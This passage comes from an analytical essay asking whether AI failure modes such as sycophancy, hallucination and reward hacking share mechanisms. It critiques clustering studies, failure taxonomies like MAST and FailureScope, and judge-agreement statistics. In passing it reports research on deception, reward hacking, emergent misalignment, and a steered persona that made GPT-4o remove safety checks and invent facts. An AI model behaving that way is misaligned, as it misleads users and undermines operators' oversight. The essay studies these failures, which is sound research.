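Remedies are another way to test whether failures with one name share a mechanism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, hallucination, deception and reward hacking. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on three to five sets of tests, and tried again. For each failure, the best method also improved results on a set of tests the agents had not seen.

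In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues did not test whether a remedy for one failure helped with another. They treated each failure separately, often in different models, such as one for sycophancy and another for deception. A proper test would apply each of the ten remedies to a separate copy of the same model, then measure all ten failures in each copy. Of the 100 results, 90 would show whether a remedy helped with a failure it was not designed for.

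When agents worked on a single set of tests, the improvement did not generalise to the others. We might expect it to if every test for a failure measured the same mechanism. But the agents may have trained the model to handle one format without changing that mechanism, so the result is only weak evidence against the realist view.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues treated the failures together because reducing one can worsen another. A set of about 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. One small training set might reduce ten failures because they share a cause, or because it contains separate lessons for each.

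*Consistency training*, which teaches a model to answer a request made under pressure as it would answer the plain request, offers a more specific hint of transfer. Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it helps against both sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests). In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best method for reducing deception relied on the same idea, and so did the best proposal from a human researcher. That researcher cited an experiment in which transferring activations from a plain prompt to a pressured one raised a model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. All three failures might therefore occur partly because the model is too sensitive to how someone asks. But Chen and colleagues define both sycophancy and deception as abandoning the truth under some kind of pressure, so a remedy that helps with both may be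 treating one behaviour with two names.

Training on good data can reduce emergent misalignment even when the data is unrelated to what caused it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.5%. But it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code, so the health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully reversing the narrow failure that started it.

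### Whether a shared direction is a shared mechanism

Different failures may share a direction because of the training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of their features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model may give dangerous advice and express a wish to rule the world because, in fiction, the same characters do both. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also holds that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning.

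A realist can accept this, since a cause that comes from human culture is still a cause. Developers who train on similar text should then get models with similar clusters of failures. But the cluster might weaken in a model trained on few stories about villains, which researchers could test.

The method used to find directions can also make two mechanisms look like one. In the two-number example, a researcher who labels both flattery and false agreement as "sycophancy" might average equal numbers of each. The average of (1, 4) and (3, 1) is (2, 2.5), so the direction from ordinary responses is (1, 1.5). Adding this direction increases both numbers, and therefore both behaviours, even though the model represents the behaviours separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a more general version of this point to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one direction.

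The general misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues found could be such a blend. This objection applies less to the toxic persona feature, because the autoencoder learned it before anyone labelled responses as misaligned, although Wang and colleagues then selected it for its effect on misalignment.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, inferring that two behaviours have separate mechanisms when they share an earlier one. Steering may change praise without changing agreement because researchers have intervened after the two processes separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only that the behaviours are separable in the part of the model they examined.

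### How finely mechanisms divide

Even if these problems were solved, someone would still have to decide what counts as one mechanism. Craver raised this objection to Boyd, and it also applies to AI models. Sycophantic and genuine agreement look like one mechanism in the early layers of Qwen3-30B and like two by layer 25. Misalignment might have one general direction, ten features, or many more, since the autoencoder has 2.1 million features. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tries to divide sycophantic agreement into subtypes. If mechanisms can be divided as finely as behaviours, we can't use them to determine how many failure modes there are.

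Researchers also choose the standard for what counts as separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues call a layer selective if steering there changes the intended behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times the largest side effect. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this standard, depending on the model and the behaviour, and a stricter one could give lower figures.

The realist's best reply is that interventions limit how failures can be divided. People choose the threshold, but the experimental results don't depend on that choice. Steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed it by 16.63 points and changed nothing else by more than about one. A proposed division fails if no one can change one part without changing the other. Finding subtypes of sycophantic agreement would not make it the same kind of failure as praise, just as discovering two kinds of chlorine atom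 did not make chlorine the same element as argon. This answers the claim that the boundaries are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that subdivision ever ends, because better tools may separate mechanisms that researchers can now change only together.

One mechanism can also produce failures that people need to distinguish. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it remove safety checks and invent facts more often. A developer might group the two failures because one repair could reduce both. But a company that uses the model to run its servers needs to know about the removal of safety checks, and a newspaper that uses it for research needs to know about the invented facts.

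The realist can reply that medicine has long classified illness by both cause and symptoms. Syphilis causes both general paresis and tabes dorsalis, but a doctor still records which one a patient has, because a patient who is losing the ability to walk needs different care from one with delusions. Researchers could likewise classify AI failures by both behaviour and mechanism. "Hallucination" would then be closer to "fever" than to "syphilis". An engineer who knows only that a model hallucinates would not know whether to supply missing facts or to find out why the model fails to use the ones it has.

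## Whether clustering finds the same failure modes twice

Anyone can collect a commercial model's failures and have a program sort them into groups, or *clusters*, even though few people can examine the model's activations. If failure modes are natural kinds, repeating this with new failures should produce much the same clusters, just as doctors found the same two groups of ARDS patients in three trials.

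### How a program groups failures

The researcher first describes each failure as a list of numbers. The list might record which of several models got a question wrong, or it might be an *embedding*, which a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researcher then chooses how to measure the distance between two lists. This means giving some numbers more weight than others, and the ugly duckling theorem shows that logic alone can't determine the weights. Next, the researcher chooses a method for forming groups. Finally, a person or, often, a language model reads examples from each group and names it.

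Suppose a chatbot has produced five failures: (A) an invented court case, (B) an invented journal article, (C) a wrong date for a treaty, (D) agreement with a user's wrong sum, and (E) praise for a bad essay. The distances in this table are made up.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| B | | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| C | | | 8 | 9 |
| D | | | | 3 |

A hierarchical method starts with each failure in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups. In the simplest version, the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members. For example, with five failures labelled A to E, A and B join at a distance of 1, and D and E join at 3. C joins A and B at 5, and the two remaining groups join at 8. These joins form a tree, and the researcher gets groups by cutting it at some height.

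| Height of the cut | Groups | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A and B; C; D; E | 0.33 |
| 4 | A and B; C; D and E | 0.59 |
| 6 | A, B and C; D and E | 0.60 |

The *silhouette score* in the last column is a common way to choose between cuts. For each failure, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

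(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

A score near 1 means the failure is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 means it is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means another group is closer. By convention, a failure that is alone in its group scores 0. When we cut the tree into two groups, C has a = (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 and b = (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, so its score is 3/8.5 = 0.35. The average over all five failures is 0.60. Three groups score almost as high, so a small change in the distances could put three groups ahead of two.

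The method produces a tree even if there are no groups to find. Take five women who are 160, 161, 163, 166 and 170 cm tall, from a population in which height varies smoothly. The method joins their heights at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, and we can cut this tree into two, three or four groups too.

### What mathematicians have proved about clustering

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can meet all three of these requirements, though each seems reasonable. *Scale invariance* requires that the groups stay the same when we change the unit of distance. *Richness* requires that the method be able to produce any division of the cases, given suitable distances. *Consistency* requires that the groups stay the same if we move the members of each group closer together and the groups further apart.

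Three simple rules for cutting the tree of five failures each break one requirement. If we always cut the tree into three groups, we can never get two, which breaks richness. If we always cut at a distance of 4, we get three groups, but multiplying every distance by ten leaves all five failures separate, which breaks scale invariance. We could instead cut at 40% of the largest distance. The largest distance is 10, so we cut at 4 and again get three groups. But if we double the distances from D and E to the other three failures, the largest distance becomes 20, so we cut at 8, and C joins A and B. The groups have changed although we only moved one group further from the others, which breaks consistency.

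Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from how Kleinberg stated the requirements. Once D and E are far away, it is reasonable to treat A, B and C as one group. Ackerman and Ben-David applied the requirements to measures of how good a grouping is, rather than to methods that return a single grouping. Consistency then means that moving groups apart must not lower the original grouping's score, though another grouping may now score higher. They showed that measures can meet all three requirements in this form. Anyone who wants a single list of groups still has to give up at least one of Kleinberg's original requirements.

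Researchers often defend their clusters by showing that they are stable, meaning that the method returns nearly the same groups when the data change slightly. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed that stable groups need not be real. They studied methods such as k-means, in which the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program looks for the k centres that lie closest to the data. With enough data, such a method is stable if one grouping is better than all others by the method's own measure. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two groups will cut the line near the middle every time, although nothing separates the halves. Points spread evenly over a disc have no real groups either, but the disc's shape makes the result unstable, because a cut at any angle is equally good and the groups therefore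 change from sample to sample.

The statistician Christian Hennig goes further in *What are the true clusters?* (2015), arguing that data alone do not determine the true clusters because researchers want clusters for different reasons. One may want the members of each group to be alike, while another may want gaps between the groups, and these aims can conflict. In a long chain of failures, each one may resemble the next although the two ends have little in common. Someone looking for gaps should keep the chain whole, but someone who needs one remedy per group may have to split it. Hennig asks researchers to state their aim and choose a method that suits it, a position close to the moderate purpose view.

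### The biotypes of depression

Psychiatric researchers have already had a serious dispute over clusters. In 2017 Andrew Drysdale and colleagues reported four "biotypes" of depression in *Nature Medicine*. They scanned patients' brains and measured how activity in different regions rose and fell together. They selected the symptom-related connections between regions, combined them into two scores, and used hierarchical clustering on those scores to sort 220 patients into four groups. The groups differed in their symptoms and in their response to magnetic stimulation of the brain. A program could assign new patients to these groups with 82–93% sensitivity and specificity.

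That accuracy doesn't show that there are gaps between the clusters. Once someone has chosen a threshold, a program can also learn to tell "tall" from "very tall" people and assign new people correctly, even though there is no gap between the two groups.

Richard Dinga and colleagues followed the same procedure in 2019 with 187 people who had depression, anxiety or both. They also found extremely high correlations between brain connections and symptoms, and three clusters fitted their data best. They then added tests that the original study had lacked. In one, they shuffled the data to remove any real link between brain connections and symptoms, and repeated the analysis, including the selection of connections. The correlations were often just as high, because picking the most promising connections out of thousands will produce a strong correlation even in noise.

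Dinga and colleagues simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution, with no groups in it, and clustered them as they had clustered the real patients. The real clusters were not clearly more distinct than the simulated ones. This shows that the procedure can produce convincing biotypes when there are none. It does not prove that depression has no biotypes, because the sample was small and differed from Drysdale's.

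### FailureScope

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to cluster language model failures by which models fail each task. Saban pooled 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and gathered results for 18 models. Saban kept only the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had failed.

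Each task has two lists of numbers, an embedding of its text and a record of which models passed it. Saban weighted the two lists, joined them, and compressed the result to 30 numbers. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, groups tasks that lie close together and leaves the rest unassigned. The table shows how the clustering changed with the weight given to the text. The pass/fail record received the remaining weight.

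| Weight on the text | Clusters | Silhouette | Tasks left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.21 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.12 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 16.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 45.2% |

Saban chose a weight of 0.1, which produced 25 clusters. The paper cites the silhouette score as the reason, but three other weights scored higher. The chosen weight does leave far fewer tasks unassigned, which matters to anyone who wants every failure categorized.

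The treatment of missing data had a similar effect. Results were missing for 55% of the entries, and Saban filled each gap with the average for that model. Filling the gaps with zeros gave 10 clusters instead of 25, and filling them with one half gave 14. Both had much higher silhouette scores, 0.77 and 0.68. An appendix reports 7 to 10 clusters before a final step that divides the largest one in two. That step adds only one cluster, so it cannot bring the total to 25.

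Saban reran the chosen setting and got 23 clusters. But when Saban resampled the tasks 50 times, keeping their numbers fixed, the groupings had an average agreement of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. So the clusters hardly depended on which tasks were in the sample, but the number of clusters depended heavily on how Saban had described the tasks.

A silhouette of 0.12 is low, so Saban tested whether it could have arisen by chance, using the 23 clusters from the rerun, which had a silhouette of 0.14. Saban separately shuffled each model's passes and failures among the tasks, which kept the model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. In 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085 and never reached 0.14.

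This rules out the models failing independently of one another, but hardly anyone would have expected them to. It is much weaker evidence for separate groups of failures, because Saban kept the original cluster labels during the shuffling. HDBSCAN had drawn those clusters to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data badly. Dinga and colleagues let the method find new clusters in each simulated dataset, which made the comparison with ungrouped data fair. Saban explains that rerunning the clustering 1,000 times would have taken up most of the experimental budget, but even 100 reruns would have been more informative.

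The filter also built some of the pattern into the data. All four filter models failed the same 836 of the 1,253 tasks, or 67%. According to the paper, each model fails between 77% and 87% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, all four would fail the same task only about 42% of the time. Shuffling therefore breaks up one large block of shared failures, and that block alone could make the real data beat the shuffled data.

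Differences in task difficulty could produce the same result without any real groups. In a simple example, a weak, a middling and a strong model all pass the easiest 25 of 100 tasks. Only the weak one fails the next 25, only the strong one passes the 25 after that, and all three fail the hardest 25. Tasks with the same results form four perfect clusters, with a silhouette of 1. But these clusters are sections of a single scale of difficulty, like blood pressure readings sorted into ranges. If we shuffled each model's results and kept the labels, the silhouette would fall to about 0 or below, so the clusters would easily pass Saban's test.

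A better test would simulate tasks that differ only in difficulty, with the formula Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to place models on a scale, and repeat the whole clustering procedure on each simulated set. If the real clusters still stood out from the simulated ones, that would be evidence of more than one scale, but not of gaps between failures.

Some of Saban's clusters do not fit a single scale of difficulty. In the business governance cluster, the four filter models failed 93–100% of the tasks, while the older Llama-3 70B failed only 7%. But Saban took the Llama results from a public leaderboard and scored the filter models separately, so the difference could come from the scoring.

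The benchmark totals give more reason to suspect this. All four filter models failed 453 of the 500 problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, but only 4 of the 164 in HumanEval, which also asks for short Python programs. They all failed 356 of 500 questions in MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Four models guessing independently would all be wrong on about 158. A fault in the scoring or question format would explain these totals more easily than a lack of knowledge. It might also explain why Saban found general-knowledge questions from MMLU in the same clusters as programming problems from MBPP.

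If so, some of these clusters could be real groups with a shared cause, but the cause would be in the test. Saban found such a case in another dataset, which covers 363 conversations with five models. One of its six clusters contained 21 conversations in which GPT-5.4 was almost the only model to fail, and Saban attributes this to the testing software. The silhouette for these conversations was 0.92, but that is easy to reach with five pass/fail results per conversation. Only 32 patterns are possible, so many conversations have identical results and a distance of zero from each other.

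### Predicting the failures of a new model

Prediction is a more demanding test than a silhouette score. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and predicted in which clusters the missing model would fail at least half of the tasks. The score is the chance that a cluster where the model fails gets a higher predicted risk than one where it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Copying the record of the most similar model scored 0.88, while going by what most models did scored 0.74. A related method that used the five most similar models scored from 0.51 to 1.00, depending on which model was left out.

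This shows that similar models fail similar tasks, but it is less clear that the clusters improved the predictions. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano fail the same questions, one model's failures will predict the other's under any sensible grouping, including the original six benchmarks. To show that the clusters matter, Saban would have had to repeat the predictions with tasks grouped by benchmark or by difficulty and get worse results. Saban also warns that the method may not extend to models much stronger than the ones used to build the clusters.

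Saban did compare groupings for another purpose, finding a model's weaknesses with few tasks. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, the estimated ranking of weaknesses matched the true one with a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread over the benchmarks and 0.34 for tasks chosen at random. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks did slightly better than spreading them over the clusters, 0.76 against 0.74. The weaknesses were defined as failure rates in Saban's own clusters, which favours a method that samples from them. The clusters may still be useful to a developer with little money for testing, whether or not they are natural kinds.

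### Categories written by a language model

Another approach asks a language model to write the categories instead of using distances. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to about 7,000 failures from 35 datasets. For each failure, a language model compared the wrong answer with correct ones, identified the first major error and gave it a short label. The model then sorted the labels into categories, revised the categories as it saw more labels, and assigned each error to one. This produced the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas, such as "logical reasoning error", "missing required element" and "unit conversion error".

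The instructions allow at most 25 categories by default, forbid overlap, and ban vague categories such as "Other". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the final categories did not overlap, and suggest that the process may therefore not be sensitive to sample size. But a model that follows these instructions will write categories that appear separate even if the failures are not. Some failures would still be hard to place. For example, a proof that omits a required step could count as "missing required element" or as "incomplete reasoning", which covers missing proof steps.

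Their accuracy check would probably miss such cases. They showed a second language model an error with its assigned category and another chosen at random, and it preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. Choosing between neighbouring categories is difficult, but most random alternatives are easy to reject. Few judges would label a failed unit conversion an "inappropriate refusal", for example.

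Recording only the first major error makes failures easier to count, but it hides which errors occur together. If answers with invented facts also tended to contain faulty reasoning, the two errors might share a cause, but a scheme with one label per failure cannot show that they occur together.

The best evidence that these categories can be found twice comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand into reasoning errors (39%), lack of knowledge (35%), calculation errors (12%), misunderstood questions (4%) and others (10%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran their method on the same benchmark and got a similar distribution, although one of the human categories corresponded to two of theirs, and they had no "other" category because the method's instructions rule it out. People and a language model can therefore arrive at much the same broad categories.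 This may reflect real divisions among the errors, but the language model was also trained on a lot of text in which people divide errors into reasoning, knowledge and calculation.

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, repeated a search for failure modes and compared the results. A language model compared wrong solutions with correct ones, described where they diverged, and merged the descriptions into failure modes. Yang kept the five that seemed most important. For each of six groups of similar problems, Yang ran the search three times at each sample size (5, 10, 20 and 40 problems). To compare two lists, Yang divided the number of modes they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two lists of five that share four modes score 4/6 = 0.67. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, so most of the modes usually recurred.

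The order of importance was much less reliable, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.00 to 0.71. More data didn't consistently help. For algebra, the overlap was 0.59 with both five and 40 problems. A developer could therefore expect a second search to find most of the same names, but should be cautious about using the order to decide which failure to fix first. Because each search used the same method and the same kind of problem, the recurring names could come partly from the language model's habits of description.

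### Clusters that follow the questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for failures and cluster them. The program starts with questions from existing benchmarks and writes new ones, sometimes moving to a new topic and sometimes varying a question that the model being tested has already failed. Another model describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program clusters embeddings of the question and the description together. This is meant to group failures by how the model fails, not just by subject.

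Huang and colleagues tested how much the clusters depended on two HDBSCAN settings, one of which is the smallest number of failures that can form a cluster. They tried five values of each. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they calculated the fraction of all combinations in which the two were together. This fraction averaged between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model that had produced the failures. Huang and colleagues conclude that the failure modes are not sensitive to the settings. That seems fair for averages near 0.82, but an average of 0.55 means that pairs were apart in almost half of the combinations.

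For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN left 32–51% of the failures outside any cluster. These could be one-off errors, or they could belong to failure modes that the search had not sampled often enough.

The number of clusters also changed with the model that wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6 clusters of failures when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did. GPT-5.2 had 10 both times. Gemini failed on 56% of Llama's questions and 31% of Claude's, and a larger set of failures can form more clusters of the minimum size. This may help explain why, across the 12 models in the main experiment, those with more errors had more clusters (r = 0.86). Huang and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways.

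Equal numbers of clusters would not show that the clusters were the same. As with the ARDS groups, someone would have to match the clusters found with Claude's questions to those found with Llama's, then check whether failures from one set fell into the matching clusters of the other.

People found the clusters coherent. Given four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. But they may sometimes have recognized it by its subject alone. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerns hyperfine splitting, a detail of how certain molecules absorb microwaves. This cluster identifies a subject the model gets wrong rather than how it goes wrong. The search adds to this problem. Varying a failed question several times creates a group of similar questions, much as the billionaire's factory makes identical widgets.

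Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the link between clusters and questions explicit in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave two copies of a model half of a puzzle each and measured how much worse the pair did than one copy with the whole puzzle. The 32 puzzles came from three families: finding paths through space, answering questions about relations, and satisfying constraints. To find out what went wrong, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 700 failed conversations, turned the descriptions into counts of words and word pairs, and clustered them with k-means.

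The researchers chose 16 clusters because this was the smallest number at which the failures in each cluster came mainly from a single family of puzzles. They say further splits only divided failures within one type of task and revealed no new mechanisms. But they defined the puzzle families themselves, so under this rule the number of failure modes depends on how they designed the test. The rule also assumes that a cluster containing two families is too broad. If two agents can fail to check each other's claims in the same way in a maze and in a seating plan, the rule will tend to put cases of the same failure in different clusters.

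The cluster names also support this. One cluster consists of failures to verify that a triangle exists, and most of them come from a puzzle about counting triangles. Sun and colleagues had forbidden the naming model to use general words such as "verification" and "share" because they feared it would give different mechanisms the same name. The ban is reasonable, but it also prevents the model from identifying a general failure if there is one.

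The researchers then read the 16 names and sample conversations and themselves grouped them into four stages at which a conversation can break down. The agents make claims that neither half of the puzzle supports, fail to ask for missing facts, fail to combine what they know, or accept an answer without working it out again. These stages come from an existing theory of human conversation. They overlap, since 67% of the failed conversations broke down at two or more.

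Sun and colleagues have better evidence for the stages than the clusters provide. For each stage, they added an instruction to the prompt, such as to ask the partner for missing facts, and the four instructions together closed a substantial part of the gap between the pairs and the single model. When they removed one instruction at a time, the most important one differed between puzzle families. A realist needs this kind of result, and it would count just as much if Sun and colleagues had taken the four stages from the theory without clustering anything.

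## Whether judges and taxonomies agree with one another

To use any list of failure modes, someone has to decide which mode each failure belongs to. If two judges sort the same failures differently, a mode's published rate depends on who did the sorting. Researchers also can't test whether hallucinations share a mechanism or a remedy until they agree on which failures are hallucinations.

But judges can agree on an arbitrary rule, such as sorting failures by the day of the week, and they can disagree about a real boundary that is hard to see. In 1880, two doctors judging by symptoms alone might well have disagreed about which patients had general paresis, even though some of those patients had syphilis in the brain and others did not.

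### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 failures is a hallucination. They both say yes to 40 and both say no to 40, and each alone says yes to another 10, so they agree on 80% of the failures. Each says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 25% and both say no to 25%, agreeing on 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

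Kappa also depends on how common the category is. Suppose the same judges look for leaked passwords, which are rarer. Both say yes to 5 failures and no to 85, and each says yes to 5 that the other rejects. They now agree on 90%. But each says no 90% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The judges agree more often than before but have a lower kappa, so comparing kappas for a common failure and a rare one is risky.

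### One failure with two labels

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure a failure mode called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models answered mathematical word problems in eleven languages and gave 1,546 wrong answers.

The judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It checked each wrong answer separately for evidence of Collapse, Reasoning Drift (the early steps are right, but a later error spreads through the rest) and badly formatted output. A program then went through these categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one for which Claude had found evidence. Failures with no such evidence went into a residual category.

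Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. Both could apply, for example, when a problem describes a tank that fills at 5 litres a minute for an hour and at 3 litres a minute after that. A model that mentions the change, works out the first hour correctly and then keeps using 5 has dropped a fact it had already mentioned and made a late error that makes the remaining steps wrong.

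The label for such a failure depends on which category the program checks first. Across the six possible orders, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of all failures, and Drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Beesetty had originally checked for Collapse first and found it the most common failure in all twelve models. Swapping the Collapse and Drift checks made Drift the most common in eleven of them, although Claude's findings about each answer were the same. Beesetty therefore withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure. Any scheme that gives each failure a single label, as ErrorAtlas does, could have the same problem.

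The overlap was larger in weaker models. It fell to 38.7% when Beesetty left out the four models that solved fewer than 10% of the problems. It was lowest, at 10.9%, for Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude was judging its own answers, so that figure is hard to interpret.

Overlap alone doesn't count against natural kinds, since a patient can have both flu and a broken leg. But the model in the tank example made only one mistake. It has two labels because Collapse describes what the model did with a piece of information and Drift describes when the solution went wrong, much as the same injury could be recorded as a broken leg or as a skiing accident.

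### Human judges and an automated judge

Beesetty then had native speakers of all eleven languages judge 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude about which answers were correct (kappa 0.932). They considered 142 of the answers wrong, but hardly agreed with Claude about which of these were cases of Collapse.

| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
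| Claude: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

Claude and the speakers gave the same verdict on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Claude found Collapse in 66.2% of the answers and the speakers found it in 36.6%, so they would have agreed on 45.7% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.093.

A figure this low could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that Claude applied it unusually. To find out, Beesetty had a second speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. These speakers found 21 answers unclear. On the other 121, agreement between the two rounds of speakers was 0.659, and neither round's agreement with Claude exceeded 0.094.

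The instructions explained most of the gap. The speakers had answered a yes-or-no question with an example, while Claude had no example and had to search every answer for evidence of every category. Claude also had a broader definition of Collapse, which included parts of a problem that the model had invented. Beesetty gave Claude the speakers' instructions and compared it with the second round of speakers on the 106 answers that all the judges could classify. Its agreement with them rose from 0.147 to 0.636, but its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

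Part of the disagreement also came from a mistake in the test. In two problems, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. This changes the right answer from 89% to 11%, so a model that solved the translated problem correctly got no credit. Claude found Collapse in 27 of the 32 affected answers, while the two rounds of speakers found it in 4 and 8. But excluding these two problems in every language raised the original kappa only from 0.093 to 0.180.

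A realist can point out that people working independently from a short definition found much the same cases of Collapse. The low agreement with Claude came mostly from its instructions, so it is not evidence that the category has no real boundary. Someone who thinks people draw failure categories to suit a purpose can reply that the boundary moved when Beesetty changed the instructions, though the failures were the same. Both rounds of speakers also had the same example, which Beesetty concedes may have led them to the same narrow reading. Nobody asked the speakers about Drift, so their agreement can't show that Collapse and Drift are separate failure modes.

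The 21 unclear answers give some support to the view that failures differ by degree. Counting them all as Collapse lowers agreement between the two rounds from 0.659 to 0.467, though counting them all as something else hardly changes it.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its 22 problems are variations on only eight school mathematics problems. Each language had one judge per round, and Beesetty judged Telugu in the first round. The kappa figures may therefore not carry over to other failure categories. The point about order is safer, because it follows whenever categories overlap and each failure gets one label.

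Other studies also found more agreement about what happened than about how to classify it. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people examined 536 failures in systems of several AI agents. All three picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases, but chose exactly the same categories in only 52%. Agreement was lowest for "repeated or stalled progress" (a multi-judge kappa of 0.374), perhaps because stalling is a matter of degree. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students matched the official labels for the source of a risk and for the resulting harm about 85% of the time. The paper attributes language models' poor scores at identifying the failure mode partly to ambiguity in the labels.

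### How MAST reached high agreement

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement for MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. MAST covers systems in which several language-model agents work together; one might write a program while another tests it. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In "information withholding", for example, one agent learns that the username must be a phone number but doesn't tell the agent that keeps trying to log in with an email address.

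The researchers began without a list of categories. They read more than 150 traces (records of agents at work) from five systems. They labelled the failures they found and compared each new label with the existing ones until they learned nothing new from further traces. Then they grouped the labels into a first version of the taxonomy, and three of them independently used it to classify failures in five traces. When they disagreed, they rewrote definitions and split, merged, added or deleted failure modes. They tested each version on new traces.

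| Test | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Round 1: five traces, first version | 0.24 |
| Round 2: five new traces, revised version | 0.92 |
| Round 3: five more new traces, same version | 0.84 |
| Two systems that the researchers had not used to build the taxonomy | 0.79 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of rounds 2 and 3. Using new traces was good practice, because it shows that the judges had not just memorised their decisions about the old ones. But the same three people had by then spent hours settling their disagreements, so round 2 can't show how well a stranger would do with only the written definitions. The samples were also small, since five traces and 14 modes give only 70 yes-or-no decisions. If a fifth of the answers were yes, the difference between 0.92 and 0.84 would amount to about two decisions.

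More importantly, the researchers revised the taxonomy until they agreed. This favours modes that are easy to recognise, whether or not the failures in each mode share a cause. In their 2026 work on adaptive taxonomies, Cemri and colleagues use a program that keeps a taxonomy only if four language-model judges apply it with enough agreement. They acknowledge that this shows the taxonomy can be applied consistently, but not that it is correct.

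Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply MAST. Its agreement with the human experts was 0.58 when it had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had examples. As in Beesetty's study, the judge's instructions made a large difference. Unlike Beesetty's program, MAST lets one trace have several failure modes, so its counts don't depend on the order of the checks.

MAST's list of failure modes depends on what the researchers counted as failure. In one trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs, though a single request would have been enough. MAST has no mode for this because the researchers deliberately left out inefficiency. A company that pays for every message might have listed inefficiency first.

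### What happened when others used MAST

If the 14 modes are natural kinds, researchers who study other systems should be able to use them with little change, and some have. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, and the judges chose the same main label for 87.5% of the failures they compared. The two main failures were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input, the second of which made up only 0.17% of failures in the original study. The same failure mode can occur at very different rates in different systems, as a disease can in different populations. However, a researcher who can choose from only 14 labels will always find that the failures fit some of them.

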